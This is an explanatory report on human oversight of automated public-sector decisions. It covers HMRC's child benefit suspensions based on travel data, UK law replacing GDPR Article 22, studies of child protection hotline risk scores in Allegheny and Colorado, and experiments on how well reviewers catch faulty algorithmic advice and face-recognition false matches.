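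If the Home Office does not remove the false record of the trip to Spain, another data match could find it. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays most other benefits, is considering using the same data. HMRC also proposes to search a longer period of travel again, though it says it will take steps to avoid investigating the same people twice for the same absence.

### The risk assessment and the regulator

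In a data protection impact assessment, HMRC officials called the risk of wrong flags "remote" and "tolerable" and the likely harm "minimal", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. The Detail obtained the assessment under freedom of information law. The officials expected appeals to correct mistakes and decided not to consult parents.

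A separate equality assessment correctly estimated that the scheme would affect less than 1% of recipients who were in fact eligible. In the pilot, HMRC suspended payments to 1,411 eligible people out of a sample of 200,000, or 0.7%, but they made up 39% of everyone it suspended. HMRC needed the first percentage to judge the risk to a typical recipient and the second to judge how far an official should trust a flag. It could calculate both by the end of the pilot, and data protection law requires an organisation to review its assessment when the risk changes.

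Outside oversight focused on the data transfer. A cross-government board approved the exchange between the two departments and considered whether it was lawful, necessary and secure, but its remit did not cover how HMRC then treated claimants. HMRC did not tell the board that it was dropping the payroll check. The board has since said it would expect to be told of such a change, and it now asks organisations every year to declare any such changes.

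This division helps to explain an internal report that HMRC sent to the Cabinet Office in mid-November. According to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*, officials wrote that the data exchange was working "as expected" and still predicted that 64% of cases would prove ineligible. They also defended immediate suspension as a way to prompt people to get in touch. It does, but it also stops payments to people who have done nothing wrong.

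The digital rights organisation Open Rights Group told Parliament in December 2025 that HMRC had breached its duties of fairness and accuracy and had assessed the risks badly. The group was equally critical of the data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and saw no sign that it had opened a formal investigation. An HMRC spokesperson had said that the ICO sat on the board that oversaw such exchanges and knew of the agreements. The ICO told The Detail that it remained in contact with HMRC and was considering the information it had received.

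HMRC says it takes data protection very seriously and that the travel data let it contact fewer than 2% of recipients instead of regularly asking all of them to reconfirm their claims. This is an advantage for privacy, but the search covered far more people than HMRC contacted. The pilot matched about 2% of the claimants whose details HMRC sent, and HMRC said the rate was similar in the rollout, where the Home Office returned 40,537 matches. That implies HMRC sent the details of about 1.9 million people.

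### The law that replaced Article 22

The first rollout took place under Britain's version of Article 22 of the GDPR. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones. Organisations may now make significant, solely automated decisions in most circumstances if they provide safeguards, but they still need a legal basis for using the data.

| Article | What it does |
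|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and a significant decision as one with a legal or similarly significant effect |
| 22B | Restricts significant, solely automated decisions that use sensitive data |
| 22C | Requires safeguards for other significant, solely automated decisions as well as those that 22B allows |
| 22D | Lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a similarly significant effect, and on safeguards |

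An agency can provide all the safeguards (information, a chance to comment, human intervention and a way to contest the decision) after the decision has taken effect. The Act therefore does not require HMRC to verify a match or warn a family before a computer suspends its benefit.

Sensitive data include information about health, ethnic origin and religion. Under Article 22B, a significant decision based even partly on such data cannot be solely automated, with two exceptions. The first is where the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the data involved. The second is where the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of the sensitive data serves a substantial public interest recognised in law. Flight records are not usually sensitive data, but a doctor's letter is. HMRC would probably need legislation authorising it to let software read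 uploaded medical letters and end claims without an official. As long as an official meaningfully decides, Article 22B does not apply, though the ordinary restrictions on health data do.

What the staff did determines whether any of these articles would have covered the child benefit suspensions. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025) quotes Marks's assurance that HMRC makes no automated decisions to end entitlement. HMRC told the auditors that suspensions were not automated either, because staff made them by hand, following guidance and considering circumstances such as a request for more time.

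Article 22A requires anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. The law defines profiling to include automated analysis of a person's location or movements, which fits the travel match well. In its AI guidance, which predates the 2025 Act, the ICO applies much the same test of authority, competence and relevant data as the European regulators.

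HMRC's decisions to end claims probably meet this standard where staff read a family's evidence. The suspensions are harder to defend because the temporary staff did not check payroll records first, and the published outcomes include no group of families whose matches they examined and rejected after the routine exclusions. These staff mainly lacked information that would have let them disagree with the match. Time may not have been the main obstacle, since Marks said that the expansion brought 180 extra counter-fraud staff, and even in the busiest week there were only about 29 new enquiries for each of them.

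If the suspensions were solely automated, the old Article 22 would have required HMRC to show that a law authorised them. The new articles would require it only to provide the safeguards. The families already had most of these: a letter, an invitation to send evidence, and an official who read their replies. Article 22C would therefore have changed little for them, even if HMRC's description of its process was wrong.

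Ministers could use Article 22D to strengthen the safeguards, for instance by requiring verification before a benefit stops. Broader reform may come from the Law Commission, which advises on changes to the law in England and Wales. The Commission has chosen automated decision-making in the public sector as one of ten new projects, according to Local Government Lawyer.

### The duty to make inquiries

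The *Tameside* duty to take reasonable steps to get the necessary information applies whether or not an official was meaningfully involved. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to defend its decision if it cannot explain the source, relevance or quality of its main data. HMRC could explain all three, but its difficulty is that it knew the data's weaknesses and held other records that could have made up for them.

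A family challenging the suspension of its child benefit would have a respectable case. HMRC needed to know whether the parent still lived in Britain. For many people it could have checked this quickly, using a method from the pilot that it dropped because of a staffing problem, not because the method failed. But child benefit legislation gives HMRC discretion to suspend a payment when entitlement is in doubt, and courts are reluctant to tell an authority how much to investigate. HMRC could also argue that the letter was the inquiry. A court might accept that, especially as a suspension is temporary.

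The duty may also apply to how HMRC designed the scheme. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines the duty as a ground for challenging public bodies that fail to collect information about their work as a whole. HMRC could not tell the auditors how many families had received the 73-question form or how long it took on average to restore a payment. If a court required HMRC to have such figures before expanding a scheme, the duty would protect many more people than a ruling on one family's suspension.

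Few people would go to court over a suspension. A family with two children receives about £195 a month at 2026–27 rates, much less than a lawyer would cost, and HMRC would probably restore the money before a hearing. A campaign group would be a more likely claimant. But the ICO can enforce the accuracy duty without waiting for a family to sue.

The American law on computer matching would have fitted this case better than any of the British rules. If child benefit were a federal benefit covered by that law, HMRC would have had to verify the match independently, notify the family and wait for a reply before suspending payment. The second rollout comes close to this, with a payroll check and a month's notice, but neither the accuracy duty nor the 2025 Act expressly requires these steps to come before suspension. HMRC adopted that sequence by policy and could change it again if it runs short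 of experienced staff again.

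## Child protection hotlines in the United States: two studies of officials using risk scores

The best field evidence in favour of human review comes from child protection hotlines in Pennsylvania and Colorado. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave some families the wrong risk score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that officials' decisions followed the correct scores more closely than the incorrect scores they were shown. In a large Colorado county, Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in which teams of social workers could see a risk score for some families but not others. Children in families whose scores were visible later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. Neither county let the software decide alone, so the researchers had to estimate what the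 officials added.

### What the official decides and what the score adds

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year alleging child abuse or neglect. A hotline worker writes down the caller's account. An official or a team then has a few minutes to decide whether to send an investigator to the home. If they decide against it, the family may never learn that anyone called.

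Pennsylvania requires an investigation whenever the allegation meets its legal definition of abuse, so officials there can choose whether to investigate mainly in neglect cases. A wrong decision may leave a child in danger or put a family that has done nothing wrong through an investigation, which GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) calls "intrusive and damaging". About 37% of American children go through an investigation before they turn 18. By 2021, 26 states had considered predictive software for child welfare, according to a civil liberties survey cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023).

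The score adds a summary of the past to the caller's account of what is happening now. Allegheny officials could already look up hundreds of facts about everyone in a household, but had little guidance on how to weigh them. They also rarely heard what happened to a family afterwards, so had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

The software turns these records into a score from 1 to 20. In Colorado, the score estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14%, and 20 meant 48%, so slightly more than half of the children with the highest score would be expected to stay at home. The score predicts what agencies and courts will do, which is only a rough guide to how much danger a child is in.

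### The fault in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the official reviews the allegation and the family's records before running the tool. The original version estimated each child's risks of being removed from home and of being reported to the hotline again, and displayed the highest score in the household.

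If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in", but the official could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

The fault was in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zero instead of the real value. A family with several earlier reports could therefore appear to have none. After the county discovered the problem, analysts could recalculate the score the tool should have shown. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared both scores with the officials' decisions. They excluded cases where the law or an open investigation had removed the choice, leaving 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017.

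| Families | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score mandatory, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Correct score mandatory, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Labelled mandatory on the screen | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Shown 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Shown 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Officials overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. The first figure includes the mistaken labels, so they must have overridden fewer than 34% of the correct ones. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper with the same main title, call overrides of mistaken labels "corrective overrides". Officials who could not tell correct labels from mistaken ones would have overridden both at the same rate, so comparing the two rates tests their judgment in a way that an override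 rate alone cannot. This comparison is close to the test with planted errors that European regulators recommend.

The officials were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families who should have had the mandatory label, they investigated roughly the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. Scores that were too high created a risk of needless investigations. Outside the top band, officials investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose identical scores were correct. They investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, compared with about 45% of families overall, although what the caller said may have justified some of those investigations.

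### How much the fault can prove

Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, so large errors made up a small part of the data. A one-point error could produce a wrong label if the correct score was 17 and the screen showed 18. An official who overrode that label had not necessarily noticed anything odd.

A more serious limitation is that De-Arteaga and colleagues judged decisions against the corrected score, not against what happened to the child. Officials could open the same records that the corrected score summarised. If those records exaggerated the danger to a child, the official's decision and the corrected score might match and both be wrong.

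Officials who ignored the tool and relied on the call and the records would also have followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. However, the officials in the study clearly did not ignore it. After the tool was introduced, the share of high-scoring families they investigated rose from 58% to 71%, although the need for a supervisor's approval probably explains some of the increase. They most likely used the score as one piece of evidence and gave it less weight when the rest of the file contradicted it.

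Investigators do not see the score, so their findings provide a partial check on the hotline officials' decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, but only 15% of the others. The hotline officials had apparently picked out families with real problems. But opening a case is another official's judgement, and nobody visited the families the hotline turned away.

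The officials corrected individual decisions but apparently did not discover the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the officials might have noticed it if the screen had displayed the inputs, since a zero next to a family's long history would have looked strange. They add that a neat list of inputs might instead have discouraged officials from opening the original records. Either way, an agency needs people to check the software as well as its outputs.

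### Racial disparities in Allegheny

Later studies of the same county disagree about whether officials reduced racial disparities in the tool's recommendations or the tool reduced disparities in officials' decisions. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, simulated a rule requiring an investigation for every child in the tool's high-risk band and compared the results with the officials' decisions.

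| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Officials with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The county would have investigated more children of both races under the simulated rule, which could exaggerate the difference in percentage points. But the disparity was also larger in relative terms. Black children would have been 36% more likely than white children to be investigated under the tool alone, and were 16% more likely when officials used it. The officials therefore kept the disparity smaller than the tool alone would have made it, but the gap was almost the same as before the county bought the tool.

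The study also shows that comparisons of accuracy can change with the data and the cases included. In their first analysis, Stapleton and colleagues found the tool alone 4.5 percentage points more accurate than officials who used it. After the county sent them a corrected dataset and advised them to exclude different cases, they found the tool two points less accurate. They no longer draw a conclusion about which is better, but their finding on racial disparities hardly changed.

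Rittenhouse and colleagues studied a longer period, from 2010 to 2019, and counted reports instead of children. Before the county adopted the tool, officials were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child. Afterward, that gap narrowed by 3.3 points. The gap in removals from home within three months also narrowed, by about 1.7 points, though this result is less certain. Two of the three researchers built the tool for the county and still work with it, so they have an interest in its success, which they disclose.

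Rittenhouse and colleagues' results complicate the case for official discretion. The gap narrowed most, by 6.0 points, among the highest-scoring families, where officials needed a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. Limiting officials' freedom to override the tool seems to have made their decisions more even. The two studies could both be right, because Stapleton and colleagues compare officials using the tool with a hypothetical system with no people in it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with officials who had no tool.

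A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that Black families are better off. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group, complained that an earlier evaluation had found a smaller disparity partly because the agency opened cases on more white families. Rittenhouse and colleagues' figures also suggest that the tool led to more investigations of high-risk white families. But the share of reports that led to an investigation with no confirmed allegation fell from 25% to 20% for Black families and from 22% to 18% for white families. If those findings are accurate, fewer families of either race were investigated unnecessarily.

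### The Colorado trial

Grimon and Mills linked the agency's files to statewide hospital records to see what happened to the children, which was a much better measure of success than a corrected score.

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers went through the new reports. Someone read the caller's account aloud, and then a team member, usually the supervisor, looked up the family in the tool. The tool showed a score for each child in about half of the families, chosen at random, and no scores for the rest. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. After the lookup, the team discussed the case until everyone agreed.

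Using the score was voluntary. Teams recorded it in 73% of the cases where it was available and may have looked at it in others. The analysis covers 4,681 children.

The main outcome, the harm index, combines six types of hospital visit: high-priority admissions, injuries, avoidable emergency visits, drug exposure, diagnosed maltreatment, and assault or self-harm. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect.

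| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury visits per 1,000 children | 166 | −34 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| High-priority visits per 1,000 children | 543 | −69 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 points (−60%) | 0.004 |

The teams achieved this without investigating more families. They investigated about 30% in both groups.

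The results are encouraging but not overwhelming. The figure most likely to be quoted, a 21% fall in injuries, has a 90% confidence interval of about 2% to 39%. Grimon and Mills had registered the six types of visit in advance, but not the index that combines them. When they counted each relevant visit once instead of using the index, the p-value rose to 0.100. They also had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. Their partner's programming mistakes disrupted the randomisation, so they had to drop 238 children and adjust for family size in some of the other cases.

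Three findings make it more likely that the effect was real. All six types of visit fell. In 11% of the cases assigned to receive a score, the team tried to look it up but the system was unavailable, and those children did no better than the group without scores. Less urgent hospital visits did not fall, so families had probably not just stopped going to hospital.

Seeing the score changed which children the teams investigated, but it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often, so they were not simply following it. Investigators found an injury on about 11% of the children they visited when the score had been available, compared with 6% when it had not. The children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had less harm afterwards when the score had been available, by 0.06 standard deviations. That result is statistically weaker, but it is informative because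 the agency had not investigated these children, so the difference probably reflects better choices about which children not to investigate.

The meeting notes give some idea of how this happened. With a score available, teams were slightly more likely to mention siblings, custody, and whether a concern was new or old. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams recorded uncertainty in the notes. Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation. The notes are consistent with that, although any reminder to consider the family's past might have had some of the same effect.

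### Estimating what the algorithm would have done alone

The randomised part of the trial compares officials who had a score with officials who did not. It therefore tests whether software improves human judgement, but not whether human judgement improves on software, which is what the case for human review depends on. Grimon and Mills also conclude that officials with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but no group in the trial had its cases decided by the algorithm alone, because state law ruled that out. Under state law, officials must investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the family has no history, and may not investigate a family with a long history if the new complaint does not amount to abuse or neglect.

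Grimon and Mills had to simulate the missing group. They took the children whose teams had seen no score, ranked them by the score they would have had, and assumed that the algorithm would select the top 30% for investigation. They then estimated each child's later harm.

| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| **Officials investigated** | Use the child's real outcome | Assume the child would have done no worse without a visit |
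| **Officials did not investigate** | Subtract an assumed benefit from a visit | Use the child's real outcome |

The assumption for the top right favours the algorithm, because some of those children presumably benefited from the visit. For the bottom left, Grimon and Mills tried a range of assumed benefits from a visit. For example, if a child's harm was 0.8 and they assumed that a visit reduces harm by 0.3, they counted the harm as 0.5.

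Officials with the tool did better than the simulated algorithm as long as a visit reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The one-standard-deviation limit is generous, since children who went into foster care differed from other children by only about half a standard deviation. These assumptions also guarantee that the simulated algorithm does at least as well as officials without the tool, so the simulation can't be used to rank those two.

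Grimon and Mills claim that people and software together do better than either alone. The trial supports the claim that officials do better with the score than without it, though only modestly. That they also do better than the score alone is plausible but unproven. The algorithm was also unusually limited because it did not use the new allegation, so letting it decide alone would mean choosing whom to visit without considering what the caller reported. Officials might find it much harder to outperform software that could analyse the call.

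The evidence on fairness requires fewer assumptions, because it only involves counting the children the algorithm would have selected for investigation. The algorithm would have selected significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than officials investigated without it. The trial also suggests that seeing a low score made officials less likely to investigate Black children needlessly. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and one of the groups compared had only 23.

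A second simulation bears on Allegheny's mandatory label. Without the tool, children who would have scored 20 but were not investigated later suffered more harm than average, by almost 0.6 standard deviations. With the tool, the difference was only 0.1. A rule requiring officials to investigate every child with a score of 20 might therefore have protected some children before the tool was introduced, but would have added little once officials could see the scores.

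### When officials add information

The two hotlines had several features that could explain why their officials did better than the Dutch childcare reviewers or the Polish clerks.

| Feature | Allegheny | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Officials know what the caller said | Yes | Yes |
| They review the allegation before seeing the score | Yes | Yes |
| They can open the family's records | Yes | Yes |
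| They decide as a team | No, one official and a supervisor | Yes, about five people |
| They are free to disregard the score | A supervisor must approve at the top of the scale | Yes |

The first three features are the best candidates, because both places had them. Unlike South Africa's appeal tribunal, the officials had evidence that the software lacked. They also heard about the child before they saw a score, so they could form their own view. And they could look up the real history when a score seemed wrong.

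Neither screen explained why a score was high. The results suggest that access to the underlying facts can partly make up for a missing explanation, which does not contradict the EU Court of Justice's concern that reviewers could not assess an opaque result. The Colorado teams also knew what kinds of records the tool used and had practised on cases where the score should not decide the matter.

Team discussion may help, since a colleague can question a careless reading of the file. Grimon and Mills found signs that larger teams reduced disparities more, but team size was not randomly assigned, and no officials in the trial worked alone. Voluntary use may also have helped, because officials had no reason to defend a decision to disregard the score. Neither can be essential if Allegheny's results are sound, because most decisions there involved no team and the highest scores carried a strong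 default.

Officials' experience could matter more. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that Allegheny's officials had learned to read the records before the tool existed. Someone hired later might never develop that skill and might rely more on the score. The data cover only the tool's first 17 months, so the study could not have detected a gradual loss of skill. Neither study varied these features one at a time, which is easier to do in a laboratory.

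### The objection to linked records

The records that helped Allegheny's officials correct wrong scores also create the main privacy problem. The tool uses birth records and records from child protection, courts, jails, public benefits and behavioural health services. It draws on these for everyone connected with a report, including relatives whom nobody has accused of anything. If a mother once sought treatment for depression, a county agency may later take that into account when deciding whether to investigate her.

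Critics quoted by the Pulitzer Center object that the data mostly concern poor people. Parents who can pay for a private therapist have fewer records in county databases than parents who use public services. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes a related worry that families already under heavy surveillance have more records, which the software then treats as signs of risk.

De-Arteaga and colleagues checked whether officials were more lenient towards wealthier neighbourhoods. Among families whose correct score was in the mandatory range, the share that officials investigated did not vary with local poverty. This is evidence that officials applied the scores evenly, but it does not answer critics' objection that poor families are more likely to get high scores.

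The county's supporters have a fairly strong reply. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the tool uses only information that officials could already look up and that the county expected them to review. Without it, a hurried official would read some of the same files and weigh them inconsistently. The county also commissioned an ethical analysis before launch and an independent evaluation afterwards. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) cites research in which families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of such tools.

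That reply addresses who may see the data better than it addresses how they may use it. Permission to consult a health record when it seems relevant is narrower than permission to include it in a score for every reported family. By European standards, the county would still have to show that prediction was compatible with the purpose for which another service collected the record. A family that never hears about the report also has no chance to correct a mistake in it.

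Agencies may be able to reduce the intrusion by giving the model less data, as Colorado did. Its tool relied mainly on past child protection records, with limited data from other social services, and the agency kept the processing on state servers to protect privacy. Yet the tool was slightly better than Allegheny's at ranking children by risk. For a randomly chosen pair of children, one later removed and one not, Colorado's tool would give the removed child a higher score 76% of the time, compared with 72% for Allegheny's.

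The two counties differ, and Colorado's model used fewer kinds of data but was trained on far more cases, about 500,000, involving many more children. Still, an agency that wants to include jail or health records should first measure how much they improve the predictions. If they add very little, data minimisation is a good reason to leave them out.

Evaluating the officials also required linking sensitive records. To find out whether children were safer, Grimon and Mills needed someone to match names and birth dates in the child protection files with hospital records from across Colorado, although they themselves worked with de-identified data. Without the hospital records, they would have had to rely on the agency's own figures for repeat reports and removals from home, neither of which changed detectably.

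## Experiments on whether reviewers notice wrong advice

The hotline officials in Pennsylvania did better than most research on human review would have predicted. Green, who surveyed that research in 2022, acknowledged the Pennsylvania result but found that most of the evidence suggested people review computer advice poorly. Much of that evidence comes from experiments, where researchers know which advice is wrong and can count how often people reject it. Later experiments have had more mixed results, finding that people seldom follow a computer blindly but are often bad at choosing which of its outputs to change.

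### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green sorted his 41 laws, bills and other documents by what they expect of the person.

| What the policy does | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts decisions made solely by computer | 20 | An agency can escape the rule by adding an official who approves everything |
| Stresses that officials keep their discretion | 14 | People tend to override good outputs and accept bad ones |
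| Requires human input to be "meaningful" | 7 | None of the documents defines the term, and its usual ingredients have done badly in tests |

Reviewers are supposed to have the power to disagree, understand the system, and consider all the relevant information. American judges have the power to disagree with risk scores, and in several places they often used it to detain defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. In some experiments, explanations led people to trust wrong outputs more. Automation bias also persisted despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

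Green also objects that a promise of human review makes bad systems look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending, when sentencing people. The court knew the score had faults, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld the sentence in the case partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this circular, because there is no reason to use the score unless it may change sentences, and then it has to be good enough to rely on.

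The promise of human review can also shift blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green accepts that the investigators did poor work, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use a system known to be less accurate on Black faces in a mostly Black city.

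The objection about false reassurance would still partly hold even if reviewers were excellent. For example, someone who objects to the surveillance itself would still object if reviewers checked face matches perfectly. But it is hard to show that oversight rules cause agencies to buy bad systems, since nobody knows what the agencies would have bought without the rules. The objection about reviewers' ability is easier to test.

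Green would keep the officials but make an agency justify the system in writing before using it. He would ban some uses however accurate the software was. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm. It should keep an untrustworthy algorithm out of decisions that need a lot of discretion, but could let a trustworthy one make most routine decisions. In cases between these, people should keep deciding alone unless tests show that the software improves their decisions.

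The tests would start with members of the public in a laboratory, because they are cheap to recruit, and then move to the staff who will do the job. The agency would keep monitoring the staff after launch. It would also have to publish its justification and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

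In 2022 Green knew of no policy that required an agency to test the software and its reviewers together before launch. The Dutch data protection authority has since recommended such tests, and *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) urges American agencies to run pilots that examine how fraud examiners use a system's flags in practice. The results would apply only to the staff and procedure that the agency tested, as HMRC found after its child benefit pilot.

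### Advice that fits a stereotype

Green had run such experiments himself. In one of his 2019 studies with Chen, participants had an algorithm's help in judging the risk posed by defendants of different races. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants agreed with the algorithm more when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. The advice made predictions more accurate overall, but when participants departed from it, they were usually wrong.

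Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Two later experiments tested for it separately from automation bias. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. But in the second experiment they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, regardless of the prediction's source. The researchers repeated the design with Dutch civil servants soon after the childcare benefit scandal. They again found no automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The scandal may have made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

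The lack of automation bias in these experiments offers limited reassurance, because they compared trust in a computer with trust in an expert. People who accepted bad advice equally often from both would show no bias. It makes little difference to a claimant whether officials deferred to the software because it was a computer or because its advice seemed better than their own judgment.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts crime. It concludes that they also relied on their own beliefs, trusting and following recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. Officers who judge recommendations this way would therefore reject some faulty ones if their intuition is good, but some sound ones if they are prejudiced.

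This is a particular problem for models trained on officials' past decisions, such as Canada's visa model and the Dutch childcare model, because a bias picked up from officials will look right to the officials who check the model's advice. Reviewers would be better at catching mistakes that no official would make.

Reviewers can also override advice selectively. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites research on a bail reform in Kentucky, where judges received a recommended default based on a risk score. The judges departed from it to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. At the Pennsylvania hotline, by contrast, officials kept the racial gap smaller than the software alone would have made it. Whether discretion reduces a disparity seems to depend on who exercises it and what they believe.

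### Monitors who leave the worst advice alone

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested whether people correct the outputs that most need it. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Switzerland, predicted how well real American pupils had done in a maths test. Participants saw a profile of nine facts about each pupil, such as family background and favourite subject. With each profile, they received an estimate of the pupil's rank from 0 to 100, made by either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose the estimates so that both sources were almost equally accurate, and told participants that each source was off by 15 to 20 points on average.

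The experiment randomly assigned 108 participants to submit the estimate unchanged. The other 184 could adjust it and did so 63% of the time, so they were not simply rubber-stamping it. But their adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 points with adjustment and 17.4 without.

The table separates the worst quarter of the estimates, which were at least 26 points off, from the others. The last row is calculated from the first two.

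| | Smaller errors | Largest errors |
|---|---|---|
| Share of estimates that participants adjusted | 64% | 60% |
| Average change when they adjusted | 11.3 points | 9.6 points |
| Average change across all estimates | About 7 points | About 6 points |

The figures support Sele and Chugunova's conclusion that human monitors failed to act as an emergency brake, but the task made the model's largest errors almost impossible to spot. These errors usually occurred when a pupil had done much better or worse than the profile suggested. Participants saw the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback, so they had little way of knowing which pupils these were. A benefit official who has only the record that produced a flag is in much the same position.

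The experiment also bears on Green's worry about false reassurance. When participants could choose which source to use, they chose the model 66% of the time if they could not change its estimates, and seven percentage points more often if they could. People who could adjust the estimates were also more confident in their predictions, rating their confidence at 48 out of 100 instead of 41, although their predictions were less accurate. Students choosing a source for a small cash bonus differ from ministers buying software, but as Green would expect, keeping a person in control made an imperfect system more attractive without improving it.

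### Experts with real cases

Professionals with a full file may behave differently. Lee and colleagues ran a field experiment at a selective American university, where admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 next to each application. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate but trained on slightly different past data. The models gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants. For each of 19,545 applications, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

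Applicants were hardly more likely to be admitted when the officers saw the higher of their two scores, even where the models disagreed substantially. This is strong evidence that the officers did not simply follow the score. They also had essays, recommendation letters and information about each applicant's background, and no score led to automatic rejection.

This result is weaker evidence that officers could spot a bad score, because officers who ignored the scores would have produced the same result. Admissions also has no agreed right answer to check against. If the scores had no influence on admission, the university gained at most some help in deciding which files to read first. A benefit agency in that position would have to ask why it was processing people's data to produce the scores.

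Training may also matter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) finds that people at the United States Military Academy are less susceptible to automation bias than the general public. The difference might come from training in decision-making, or from the kind of person who enters a military academy. The paper also finds that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion.

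The result complicates Green's plan to begin with the public. Agudo and colleagues also recruited ordinary people, citing earlier research in which laypeople judged criminal cases much as professionals did. If soldiers and civil servants sometimes respond differently from the public, a test on the public can reveal a badly designed screen but can't establish how many errors an agency's own staff will catch.

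### False matches in face recognition

Modern face recognition rarely makes mistakes, but when it does, it confuses people who look very alike. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how often people notice these mistakes. They used four commercial algorithms to search almost nine million comparisons of good-quality photographs for pairs of different people whom the software would accept as the same person. They then asked 801 untrained volunteers to judge 12 pairs each, nine showing different people and three showing the same person.

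An agency can set such software to be more or less strict. The loosest setting in the study wrongly matches one in 1,000 pairs of different people, and the strictest wrongly matches one in a million. The volunteers accepted 8.5% of the false matches that only the loosest setting would let through, and 21% of those that a setting of one in 100,000 would also let through. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection fell by more than half, but their figures show that detection fell from about 92% to 79% and that the share of missed errors more than doubled.

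Loosening the software to make reviewers' jobs easier would be a mistake. Suppose an agency compares ten million pairs of photographs of different people. The middle miss rate below follows from the study's other statistics.

| Strictest setting that the false match still passes | False matches | Share that reviewers accept | False matches left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 1,000 | 9,000 | 8.5% | 765 |
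| One in 10,000 | 900 | About 10% | About 90 |
| One in 100,000 | 90 | 21% | 19 |

When the software is set to one in 1,000, all three groups reach the reviewers, who let about 870 wrong matches through. At one in 100,000, only the last group reaches them, and they let 19 through. The study did not test another ten or so matches that would pass even at one in a million. Reviewers do worse at the strict setting because the software has already removed the easy mistakes, but far fewer wrong matches get through overall.

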